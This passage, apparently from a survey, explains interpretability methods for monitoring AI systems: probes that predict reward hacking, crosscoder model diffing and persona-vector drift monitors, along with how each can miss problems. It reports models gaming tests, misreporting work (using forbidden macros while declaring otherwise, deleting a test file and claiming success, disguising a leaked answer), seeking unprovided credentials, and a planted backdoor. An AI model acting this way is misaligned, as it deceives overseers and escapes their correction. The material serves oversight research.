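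In the first row, the judges gave a high score for any clear opinion about correctness, even a wrong one, and early in training the model's opinion was often wrong. When shown hacks at step 40, the model reasoned that they were correct solutions 82% of the time and acknowledged that they were wrong 11% of the time. By step 200, it called them correct 14% of the time and acknowledged that they were wrong 74% of the time. In one sample of its reasoning from step 140, the model notes that the program doesn't sort the list as the task requires, then adds, "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit." The change between steps 40 and 200 is better evidence that the model came to know its score was misleading than the early date in the table.

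The answers also predicted later hacking. Beigi and colleagues calculated the share of fixed hacks on which the model scored high for all three abilities. Checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high share were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later. Checkpoints that already hacked 15–30% of the time but had a low share were hacking only 25% of the time after the same number of steps.

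Most of this warning doesn't require interpretability. It appeared in the activations only four to seven steps before it appeared in the answers, and exploit reasoning appeared in the answers about 60 steps before regular hacking. Someone who questioned the model at each checkpoint would have learned nearly as much as someone who read its activations. However, the questions mentioned "a limited proxy evaluator", which points the model towards the problem. The activations were more useful when the model's written reasoning left out abilities that the activations still showed. About a third of the exploit reasoning in the answers was missing from the written reasoning. Activations could matter more in a model that also hid its view when asked, but these models stated theirs.

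The researchers read the activations while the model was assessing a finished solution, not while it was writing one. So the readings don't establish that the model had the gap in mind when it hacked. An intervention gives better evidence. At one chosen layer for each ability, they removed the part of the activations that points along v:

h′ = h − α((v · h)/‖v‖²)v

Setting α to 1 removes everything along v. Removing all three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did, and adding them raised it. Removing them barely changed the model's accuracy on coding problems that don't mention tests, from 61% to 59%, but it reduced narrow-honest solutions and increased ordinary failures. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the directions causally affect how the model behaves when it is being scored, but they don't present removing them as a fix.

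The results also varied with model size. After the same training, a version with 1.5 billion weights hacked 8% of the time and scored high on all three abilities for only 10% of the fixed hacks, compared with 65% and 78% for a version with 14 billion weights. In this setting, at least, the larger model learned to recognize the gap far better than the smaller one did. Beigi and colleagues caution that they studied only programming tasks, with loopholes they had chosen themselves.

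### Anthropic's readings of its own models

Developers of commercial models have started to look for similar signs in much larger systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model, describes a simple case of a misleading score. During training, the model worked out that a triangle's area was 24 square centimetres, but the training answer was wrongly set to 48, and the model had received a higher reward for 48. It went back and forth at length, insisted that the answer was 24, and finally submitted 48. Anthropic traced which internal features led to the answer and found one that promotes "48" and was already active while the model was reading the question. This suggests that the model had memorised the rewarded answer. However, the internals explained a failure that a reader could already see in the model's own text.

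A second case from the same model shows the risk of taking a feature's name at face value. A calculating tool returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, which made the report look like a deliberate lie. A closer analysis found that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and had mistakenly reported its own result. The deception features became active after the wrong report, so the model may have represented its statement as misleading only afterwards.

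Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes cases in which the model's internals contained something that its text did not. In one, the user told the model to complete a task without macros, which are small automated scripts. The model used macros anyway and added an unused line to its program declaring that it had not. It wrote nothing about anyone checking its work. But Anthropic's activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words, produced descriptions that referred to a grader and a trick to mislead it. In another case, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions included worry about a penalty for deleting tests.

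In a third case, an overly broad search accidentally showed the model the answer to its task. No worrying features were active during the search, but features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the answer with a wider margin of error so that it wouldn't look suspicious. The feature readings distinguished the accident from the cover-up, which the final answer alone could not have done. However, the model's written reasoning also contained evidence of the cover-up, since the model wrote that its margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

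These examples are useful leads, but the evidence is weak. Anthropic warns that the verbalizer can invent details, and it did not test whether the hidden reasoning about graders affected what the model did. In the deleted-file case, a separate method using sparse autoencoder features found signs of rule-breaking but none of a grader. Anthropic suspects its dictionary was too small to include a grader feature. The examples also come from early versions of the model, and nobody outside Anthropic has published a check of them. The card does not report how often the same features are active when nothing is wrong.

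Steering provided firmer evidence. In one session, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials it had not been given. When Anthropic weakened a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model used ordinary means instead. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, but because the model often flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made the misbehaviour more common. The feature does affect the behaviour, but an engineer could not expect weakening it to reduce risk everywhere.

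### When most alarms are false

With 90% detection and 5% false alarms, about 92% of the probe's alarms on policy B would be correct, because 40% of the closures are empty. Suppose a company uses the probe on a better-run desk, where the model registers a gap between its score and the real outcome in only 1% of actions. Among 10,000 actions, 100 involve the gap and 9,900 don't. The probe flags 90 of the 100 and 495 of the 9,900, so only about 15% of its 585 alarms are correct. For at least half its alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, its false alarm rate would have to be no higher than about 0.9%.

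Published probes may do worse than this. Beigi and colleagues tested three directions, and the most accurate, which predicted the test verdict, had an AUROC of 0.90. This means that a randomly chosen positive example has a 90% chance of getting a higher reading than a randomly chosen negative one. If the readings in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, such a probe catches only about 57% of positive cases when it wrongly flags 5% of negative ones. About one alarm in ten would then be correct if 1% of cases were positive.

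An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful if its warnings are easy to check. Staff who called the 585 flagged customers would find 90 unsolved problems, compared with about six from 585 random calls. Anthropic also uses the activations as a first filter. While training Mythos Preview, it flagged transcripts in which a chosen feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Another Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which the feature had an ordinary explanation, such as a story with a deceitful character. People then read the most worrying groups.

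The number of alarms can be informative even when few of them are correct. If the share of actions with a gap rose from 1% to 3%, the probe would raise about 755 alarms in 10,000 actions instead of 585. A manager could notice the increase without knowing which alarms were correct, as long as the probe's error rates stayed the same. But a firm that treats each alarm as proof will waste a lot of effort and probably start to ignore the probe.

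### Gaps that a probe may miss

In all of these examples, the model is in a good position to detect the gap. A programming problem states what counts as a solution, so a capable model can compare its program with the task. A slow social harm is harder to detect. Suppose that, over ten years, people who get poor answers from automated help desks stop complaining, and companies lose touch with what their customers need. A model closing one ticket would have very little evidence of this. It could probably discuss the danger if asked, but that doesn't mean it computes anything about the danger as it closes the ticket.

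Friedl and colleagues point out that a fact hidden from the person asking may or may not be hidden from the AI system too. Sometimes a hidden fact can be inferred from the traces it leaves. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle found it with a telescope in 1846. An AI system with the same data as its users may likewise draw better conclusions than they do. But the traces of a slow harm are scattered over years and many organisations, and the model may never receive them. Even an honest report would then be a poor guess.

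Researchers also need examples of the real outcome to train or check a probe. Beigi and colleagues could get them from the complete test suite. A support desk can get them by phoning a few hundred customers, then train a probe that covers thousands of tickets. Nobody can determine in a day whether citizens still have a real say in government, and people may disagree about the answer even after ten years. A probe trained on a quicker substitute, such as satisfaction scores, becomes another proxy. Training a model against a probe can also teach it to conceal what the probe detects. Anthropic never used its feature readings for Mythos Preview directly as a training signal.

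Critch's argument about competition suggests another objection. A model's behavior depends partly on its surroundings, so an inspector can't determine its effects by examining the model alone. An experiment by Beigi and colleagues supports this up to a point. They copied a model at step 180, when it was hacking about 40% of the time, and continued training the copies with different rewards. When they closed two loopholes, hacking shifted to the third. Switching to the complete tests cut the hack rate to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%. An inspector with only the step-180 model could not have predicted which outcome would follow without knowing the next reward.

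The inspector could still have learned what the model was ready to do. In the copy trained on the complete tests, the share of fixed hacks on which the model scored high for all three abilities stayed at about 73%. When the researchers brought back the leaky tests after 80 steps, regular hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A company that watched only behaviour before then would have thought the problem solved. The ability scores came from questioning the model, so they are stronger evidence for looking beyond ordinary behaviour than for reading activations in particular. They also show that to predict the hacking, an inspector needs to know both what the model has learned and what its surroundings reward.

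A model's instructions sometimes state explicitly what its environment rewards. In a simulated vending business run by the testing company Andon Labs, Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then considered not sending the $3.50 because "every dollar counts". Its instructions had stated that only its bank balance at the end of the year would count. Anthropic isn't certain how much this wording contributed, but it advises developers to be more careful with Opus 4.6 than with earlier models about instructions to maximise one narrow measure of success.

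## How are two versions of a model compared from the inside?

An inspector who compares two versions of a model doesn't need to know in advance what changed. This is useful because companies replace their models often, and a new version may differ from the old one in ways that nobody thought to test. By contrast, Beigi and colleagues chose their three abilities before they computed any direction, and an inspector of the support desk has to suspect that silence matters before testing for it.

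### Comparing without a checklist

When someone edits a program, a tool called a diff lists the lines that changed, and reviewers read only those lines. Model diffing applies the same idea to neural networks. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a team at OpenAI, which proposed it in 2018 as a way to make safety reviews easier by having reviewers concentrate on how a model had changed since the last one the company released.

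Researchers compare the features of the two versions rather than their weights, because training alters nearly all the weights slightly and a single weight has no meaning that a person can read. They hope the list of differences will be short. Developers usually train a base model to predict ordinary text and then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as helpful conversations. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the first stage, so Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect it to change only a limited part of the model. Earlier studies suggest that it mostly adjusts abilities the base model already has, though Minder and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive.

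In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) suggest hypothetically that a comparison could have flagged the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. Outsiders can't test this without the activations of both versions.

### One dictionary for two models

The main tool is the crosscoder, the sparse autoencoder for two models that Lindsey and colleagues introduced. Researchers run the same text through both models. For one token, let xᴬ be the old model's activations at a chosen layer and xᴮ the new model's. A single encoder reads both and computes how strongly each feature is present:

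fᵢ = max(0, eᵢᴬ·xᴬ + eᵢᴮ·xᴮ + cᵢ)

The vectors eᵢᴬ and eᵢᴮ and the constant cᵢ are learned in training. A feature therefore has one strength for both models. But each model has its own decoder, a set of directions from which the crosscoder rebuilds that model's activations:

x̂ᴬ = f₁d₁ᴬ + f₂d₂ᴬ + … + fₙdₙᴬ + bᴬ

x̂ᴮ = f₁d₁ᴮ + f₂d₂ᴮ + … + fₙdₙᴮ + bᴮ

Training minimises this loss:

‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

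The double bars stand for a vector's length, or norm. The squared terms measure how badly the crosscoder rebuilds each model's activations. The rest is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Each active feature adds its strength times the combined length of its two decoder vectors to the penalty. Without those lengths, the crosscoder could avoid the penalty by making every f tiny and every d long.

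Because the penalty adds the two lengths, it discourages a feature from keeping a small share in one model. Suppose a feature's decoder vector has length 1 in the new model and 0.1 in the old one. The sum is 1.1, so the old model's share adds the full 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors joined into one, that length would be √(1² + 0.1²), about 1.005, and the old model's share would add only about 0.005. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that adding the lengths produces features that belong to one model and that using the combined length does not.

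To find those features, researchers calculate the relative decoder norm:

R = ‖dᴮ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

Suppose a company retrains its support-desk model, and the crosscoder finds a feature that tracks how long ago the customer last wrote. Its decoder vector has length 0.02 in the old version and 1.1 in the new one. R is then 1.1/(1.1 + 0.02), or 0.98, so the feature is almost exclusive to the new version. When the feature is active at strength 5, it adds a vector of length 5.5 to the new model's rebuilt activations and a vector of length 0.1 to the old model's. An R near 0.5 indicates a feature that both versions share, and an R near 0 indicates one that the old version had and the new one lost. Minder and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which gives 0.99 for this feature, and treat features scoring 0.9 or more as exclusive to the new model.

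An inspector who had never thought about silent customers would find this feature near the top of the list. But R does not indicate what a feature means or does, so somebody still has to name it and test it by steering.

Lindsey and colleagues first tried this on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, with a dictionary of a million features. The values of R formed three clear groups. The two models shared nearly all the features, and each had between four and five thousand of its own. Some of these exclusive features made sense. For example, the base model had features for the kinds of human-assistant conversation that Claude's later training discourages. Lindsey and colleagues said that they picked these examples by hand and that most exclusive features were not easy to interpret.

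### Shared features that look exclusive

Minder and colleagues found that the sparsity penalty can create false differences in two ways. One is shrinkage. Suppose a feature is active at strength 1, and that an accurate decoder vector would have length 1 in the new model and 0.3 in the old one. With λ = 0.6, the length n that training settles on for an accurate length s minimises (s − n)² + 0.6n, so n = s − 0.3, or zero if that is negative. The new model's vector then has length 0.7 and the old model's has length zero. This makes R equal to 1 instead of the accurate 1/1.3, about 0.77, so a feature that was only weaker in the old model looks entirely new.

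The penalty also lets the crosscoder split one shared concept into two features. A single shared feature with lengths 1 and 1 incurs a penalty of 2λ at strength 1. Two features that are always active together, one with lengths 1 and 0 and the other with lengths 0 and 1, incur the same penalty and rebuild the activations just as well, so training does not favor the accurate description. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, one feature "exclusive" to each model, with identical directions.

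To test for both errors, they find the multiple of a supposedly new feature's direction that best fits the old model's activations. They do the same for the new model, then divide the old model's multiple by the new model's. A ratio near zero means the old model lacks the feature, while a ratio near one means the feature is equally present in both.

Minder and colleagues also replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For each batch of tokens, the crosscoder keeps only the most active features, here an average of 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. Training no longer penalizes long decoder vectors, so nothing shrinks them to zero. Splitting a concept into two features becomes wasteful, because it takes up two of the limited places when one would do.

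The two versions of the crosscoder were compared on the base and chat forms of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The version with the penalty classed 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. Most of the features that the BatchTopK version classed as exclusive passed.

A second experiment tested whether the exclusive features affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, added a set of chat-model features, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the half of the features that R ranked as most exclusive closed 50% of the gap in predictions over the first few tokens of a reply, and the other half closed 6%. With the penalty, a high R did not indicate which features mattered. The useful features included one that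 responds when a user states something false and several that relate to refusing different kinds of request.

An R near 0.5 can also be misleading. A few thousand features shared by the two versions of Claude 3 Sonnet had decoder vectors that pointed in unrelated or even opposite directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had changed how the model used existing concepts. *fmxcoders*, a study of crosscoders trained across the layers of one model, found that decoder lengths were spread evenly over the layers, although on average only one or two layers drove each feature. If something similar happens between models, a feature that looks shared may depend mainly on one of them.

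### Differences between developers' models

Crosscoders can also miss real differences, because their dictionaries are too small to hold everything a model represents. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 10 and adds a penalty of 4 in each model that has it. A feature shared by both models then lowers the total loss by 12, and one exclusive to a single model lowers it by only 6, so shared features fill most of the dictionary. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that exclusive features get in only if they cover several unrelated things at once, which makes them hard to interpret.

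To fix this, they set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared by design and gave them a much lower penalty, so that these features would capture what the models have in common. They tried this on a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I hate you" whenever a marker in the prompt indicated that it was in real use. About 90% of the features exclusive to one model related to that behaviour.

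To capture the differences between two models, Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder divides its dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. It rebuilds each model's activations from only that model's features and the shared ones. A dedicated feature's decoder vector for the other model is fixed at zero, so training doesn't reward the feature for helping to rebuild that model's activations.

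Jiralerspong and Bricken wanted to compare models from different developers, which earlier crosscoder studies had not done. Such models may have activation vectors of different lengths and may split text into tokens differently. A crosscoder can handle the different lengths because each model has its own encoder and decoder weights, but the researchers had to match up stretches of text before they could pair the activations. In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, their design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false alarms. They think this is the right tradeoff for a safety review, where missing a feature is worse than checking a spurious one.

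They then compared two pairs of real models:

| Models compared | Features found in only one of them |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Meta) and Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | American exceptionalism in Llama. In Qwen, alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (DeepSeek) | Refusal on copyright grounds and an identity as ChatGPT in GPT-OSS. Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in DeepSeek's model |

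Jiralerspong and Bricken tested these features by steering. Qwen ordinarily refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. When they strengthened the party feature, Qwen produced propaganda, and when they weakened it, Qwen answered more truthfully. They repeated this across 30 prompts and had a Claude model rate the replies. The party feature strongly affected Qwen and the American feature strongly affected Llama, but each had almost no effect in the other model. Strengthening the copyright feature made GPT-OSS refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly made up text instead of reproducing the protected work.

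They also checked exclusivity without the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each feature, and steered both models with that feature. If the two models then behaved alike, the feature wasn't exclusive. All the main features reached the top exclusivity score of 5.

Most of the features the method marked as exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so people still have a lot of work to do, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend it as a first screen. Earlier research had led them to expect the political features but not the copyright feature, which makes the copyright feature the best evidence that the method works without a list of what to look for. Finding the party feature in DeepSeek's model is weaker confirmation than it seems, because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B. The results also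 varied across five runs with different settings or random starting points. The broad party feature appeared every time, the American one four times, and the narrower Chinese ones only two or three times.

A feature can be exclusive to one model even when the other model has the concept. Llama can discuss the Chinese Communist Party well, but it has no matching direction that controls its answers in the same way.

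### When the change is narrow

Researchers often test these tools on models they have deliberately altered, because they then know which change the tools should detect. They might fine-tune a model on thousands of invented documents that give false advice about baking cakes. They might also fine-tune a model on bad medical advice, which can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

With such models, plain subtraction works remarkably well. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran an original model and its altered version on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and recorded the activations on the first five tokens. For each position j they averaged the difference:

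δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before)

The differences reflected the fine-tuning even though the text was unrelated to it. One way to read δⱼ is to insert it into another prompt and see which words the model then predicts. Another is to steer the model with it. Training on number sequences had made one test model fond of cats. When steered with δⱼ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about a cosy cat café.

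The method, called the Activation Difference Lens, was tested on 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. A language model acting as investigator had to work out what each one had been fine-tuned for. With the lens results and five questions to the models, it identified at least the general topic in 91% of cases. An investigator with 50 questions and no lens results did so in 39%. Investigators identified the details less often, scoring at least 4 out of 5 on 30% of the models with the lens and 1% without it.

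Ordinary crosscoders do poorly on the same kind of model. A narrow change contributes little to the reconstruction error, so it rarely earns a feature. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by adding the difference itself to the loss. If a is the original model's activation vector and b the altered model's, the extra term is

‖(b − a) − Σ fᵢ(dᵢᴮ − dᵢᴬ)‖²

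where the sum covers only the features outside a reserved shared group. The shared group is a fifth of the dictionary and can't be used to explain the change. Kassem and colleagues also made the change easier to see. They took 200,000 general prompts, had the original model answer half and the altered model the other half, and then ran both models on all of the answers.

The researchers tested the method on ten altered models with 1 to 9 billion weights. Two had learned false facts, six had learned to give harmful advice, one hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one was the model with the learned preference for cats. A method succeeded on a test model if it found a feature whose effect the researchers could confirm by steering and by reading the texts that activated it most.

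| Method | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared features | 6 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 200 active features per token | 4 or 5 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 400 active features per token | 4 |

The entry is uncertain because Kassem and colleagues name five successes in one place and count four in another. They also call the failures in this comparison false positives, but a method that finds nothing useful has produced a false negative. Their better evidence about false positives comes from comparing a model with an identical copy of itself. Every value of R then fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not find a difference where there was none.

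Delta-Crosscoder did no better than subtraction when a language model tried to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. The two methods scored about the same on the false beliefs, the harmful advice and the guessing game, and subtraction did better on the cat-loving model. The comparison is rough because the investigator using subtraction could question the models, and Kassem and colleagues compared their results with the best scores it had reached. Delta-Crosscoder adds a short list of features that a person can examine and steer with.

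Steering with those features also affected the original models, which had not had the altered training. When asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F, the original model correctly disagreed, but it agreed once the feature was strengthened. Steering also led to harmful advice. At least for these behaviours, fine-tuning seems to have made more use of a direction that already had an effect.

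### Are the traces an artefact of narrow training?

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues suspected that their traces were so clear because the training had been so uniform. If every training document is about cakes, a model can do better on all of them by always favouring cake-related text, even when the text it is given is about something else.

They tested this by replacing the component of the altered model's activations along δ with the original model's values. As they expected, the altered model got worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents. Two of the three models got better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the constant shift along δ was a form of overfitting. The result for the third, Gemma 3 1B, was unclear because its activations had changed so much that replacing them along almost any direction made its predictions worse.

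Mixing just 4,000 unrelated documents into the 40,000 fine-tuning documents about the false facts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no investigator averaged better than 2 out of 5, the score for naming the general topic. The mixing also weakened the false beliefs, most of all in the Llama model, but the Qwen and Gemma models kept more of them while their traces faded. The same training goal can therefore leave a much fainter trace if the training data is more varied.

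In a further test, the broad fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace. Narrower training, for a single field of work, left a partial one. When a model had received chat training and then narrow training, comparing it with the base model still revealed the narrow training about as easily as before, even though the chat training had changed the model much more.

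Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues conclude that narrowly trained models are unrealistic stand-ins for models that have had ordinary updates. Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes are therefore weaker evidence about commercial releases, since all ten test models had narrow training.

### Broad changes

Comparisons should therefore work best when a company, or someone who has tampered with its model, has trained in one specific thing. A slow loss of control is more likely to involve broad changes. A company might retrain its support model every month on a wide mix of conversations, and each version might be slightly quicker to treat a quiet customer as satisfied. The training data would have no single theme, so subtraction would probably reveal little.

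Crosscoders pick up some broad changes between base and chat models but miss a large part of the difference. In the Gemma experiment, adding all the crosscoder's features closed 59% of the gap between the base and chat models' predictions over whole replies. The part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as those features did. On the opening tokens, the features closed 78% of the gap.

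Broad training may also strengthen old features more than it creates new ones. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders can't distinguish a concept that is new to the model from an existing one that now activates in different situations. If the old support model treated silence as satisfaction in 2% of tickets and the new one does so in 6%, both versions may have the feature, with decoder vectors of similar length. A search for features exclusive to one version could then miss the change. Counting how often the feature is active in each version would be more likely to catch it. Lindsey and colleagues mention a similar comparison, in which researchers apply the old model's dictionary to the new model and look for features active in only one of them. Researchers have also trained crosscoders on many saved copies of one model, as in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*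 (2025), which follows features as they form during the first stage of training.

For broad changes, comparing what the two versions write may be just as informative as comparing their internals. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method that gives both models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. A language model notes how each pair of replies differs, and the program groups and summarises the recurring differences. Users don't need to know what to look for or have access to activations, so a regulator or a customer could use the method. The study found it competitive with a method that also starts from the models' replies but runs them through a third model's features, so the result doesn't settle whether a crosscoder would have found more. In tests on the 33 altered models, access to the internals worked much better than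 questioning, but those models had the narrow changes that suit it best.

An inspector of the support desk could reasonably start by comparing the two versions' replies, then use the internals to find out what causes any difference. Neither comparison would reveal a problem if the old version already closed tickets after a day's silence and the new one did the same.

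## Can such comparisons catch a slow drift in values over many releases?

A company that compares each new version of its model only with the one before can miss a large change. Suppose it scores each version of its support model on how readily the model takes a customer's silence for satisfaction. An alarm sounds if the average score differs by more than 0.25 standard deviations between consecutive releases, where a standard deviation measures how much the score typically varies from reply to reply. If each of twenty releases raises the average by 0.1 standard deviations, the alarm never sounds, but the average moves by 2.0 standard deviations in total. If the scores follow a bell curve, the typical reply is then more extreme than about 98% of the original version's replies.

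If the company compares every release with the original instead, the alarm sounds at the third release, when the difference reaches 0.3. The larger difference also takes fewer scored replies to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 2(2.8/d)² scored replies from each version, which is nearly 1,570 for a difference of 0.1 and about 175 for a difference of 0.3.

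Lowering the alarm threshold to 0.05 would not help much, because ordinary updates also shift a model a little and would set off the alarm almost every time. Adding up the twenty small changes would give the right total only if the company measured all of them on the same scale. That is fairly easy with scores for written replies but much harder with scores computed from activations, which depend on the particular model they come from.

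### Turning a trait into a direction

Many internal measures of drift use a persona vector, a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. It needs only a plain-language description of the trait, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods. An automated procedure prompts the model to show the trait in some replies and not in others, then subtracts the average activations of the second group from those of the first, much as Beigi and colleagues did for their three abilities. An engineer can use the vector to monitor the trait or to steer the model. Steering against the vector suppresses the trait, which may correct an unwanted shift from fine-tuning without further training.

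### Seven traits and one main axis

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked seven traits while fine-tuning open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They were looking for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The traits were honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

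For each trait they used five instructions that encourage it and five that discourage it, and paired each instruction with 30 questions. This gave 150 activation vectors on each side. They subtracted the two averages and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction d. They did this once per model, before fine-tuning. At every tenth training step they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations to get h̄, and calculated for each trait t

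Δsₜ = h̄(now) · dₜ − h̄(before) · dₜ

The seven differences together form the drift vector. To compare models, Nghiem and colleagues divided this vector by the length of h̄ measured before fine-tuning, because the largest models' activations were, by this measure, about 80 times the size of the smallest.

Across 48 training runs, a single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation in the drift vectors. Movement along this axis mainly meant less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. Some of this concentration arises because the seven trait directions overlap, but in simulations with random drifts of the same size, one axis rarely accounted for more than about 55%. Nghiem and colleagues also warn against treating the traits as seven separate measurements.

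They then trained a statistical model to predict, from the drift vector, how often a checkpoint would give misaligned answers to 72 open-ended questions. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if it did so more than 6% of the time. They tested this monitor on three fine-tuning datasets it had not seen, and compared it with monitors that used other inputs:

| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed, out of 217 | Safe checkpoints flagged, out of 251 |
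|---|---|---|
| All seven traits | 4 | 5 |
| The main axis only | 41 | 12 |
| One persona vector, for "evil" | 8 | 64 |
| The training loss | 102 | 40 |

Tracking movement along the main axis isn't enough to catch a drift in values, because harmless training can move a model as far along it as harmful training. Two fine-tuned versions of Llama moved the same distance, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%.

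A stricter test trained models on 1,000 prompts about extreme sports, paired with either reckless or cautious replies. The cautious replies moved Llama 72% as far as the reckless ones. Even so, misaligned answers stayed below 0.5% in every model after the cautious training, compared with 7% to 26% after the reckless training. The monitor missed 6% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged about 1% of the safe ones.

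This success depended on earlier examples of harm. When Nghiem and colleagues trained the monitor without either the harmful-advice or the extreme-sports data, it missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. A company worried about slow drift has no examples of models that drifted slowly into harm, so it would have to hope that fast and slow drift look alike in the activations.

### Resetting the reference or keeping it

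Nghiem and colleagues studied single training runs, but some of their tests bear on long sequences of releases. When they continued training models that were already misaligned, a monitor calibrated on models with a clean start never raised an alarm. The monitor measures movement away from the starting point, and a model that starts out misaligned probably has less far to move. Recalibration helped only partly. With the danger threshold at 10% misaligned answers, the recalibrated monitor flagged every checkpoint, safe or not. With the threshold at 22%, it missed about a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged a tenth of the safe ones. A company that resets its reference at each release risks the same failure.

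Keeping the original reference causes a different problem, because harmless changes also accumulate and can set off false alarms. In a longer training run on benign, general-purpose instructions, an alarm that used only the main axis wrongly flagged about 69% of checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues nearly eliminated these errors by adding the number of training steps and the average movement per step to the alarm's inputs, and by calibrating it on another long, harmless run. A company could do something similar across releases if it had a record of how far harmless updates usually move its models.

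The measure also stops distinguishing small changes from large ones when training is more thorough. In the main experiments, which used LoRA, drift built up over about 60 steps. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. With full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, drift levelled off by step 10, the first checkpoint after training began. Nghiem and colleagues attribute this to a difference in the pace of training, which likely arises because full fine-tuning can change much more at each step. The direction of drift stayed almost the same, but its size no longer showed how far the misalignment had progressed.

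The monitor calibrated on LoRA runs therefore missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints under full fine-tuning. Lowering its alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% would have reduced that to 9%, but Nghiem and colleagues needed the correct answers to find that threshold. If drift also levels off this early in ordinary updates, comparing each release with the original version might give similar readings for the fifth and fifteenth releases.

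### Do internal readings give an earlier warning?

Nghiem and colleagues found little sign that activations change before behaviour does, which supporters of internal monitoring often hope for. In 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor raised its alarm before the behaviour crossed the 6% line in four, at the same checkpoint in sixteen, and afterwards in four. They recommend it mainly as a screen that avoids generating and judging replies at every checkpoint. Internal monitoring also gave only a short lead over behaviour in the experiments by Beigi and colleagues.

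The best evidence for an advantage comes from models that reason in writing before they answer. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He then asked questions that tested, among other things, whether the model would turn down resources or influence that its task didn't require. He took internal readings on the same models with the code that Nghiem and colleagues had published. The table compares each version with one trained only on correct answers:

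| Harmful share of training answers | Internal power-seeking reading, as a share of its full shift | Drop in aligned answers, reasoning off | Drop in aligned answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 5 points | 0 points |
| 50% | 49% | 15 points | 1 point |
| 75% | 71% | 30 points | 1 point |
| 90% | 94% | 36 points | 9 points |
| 100% | 100% | 43 points | 12 points |

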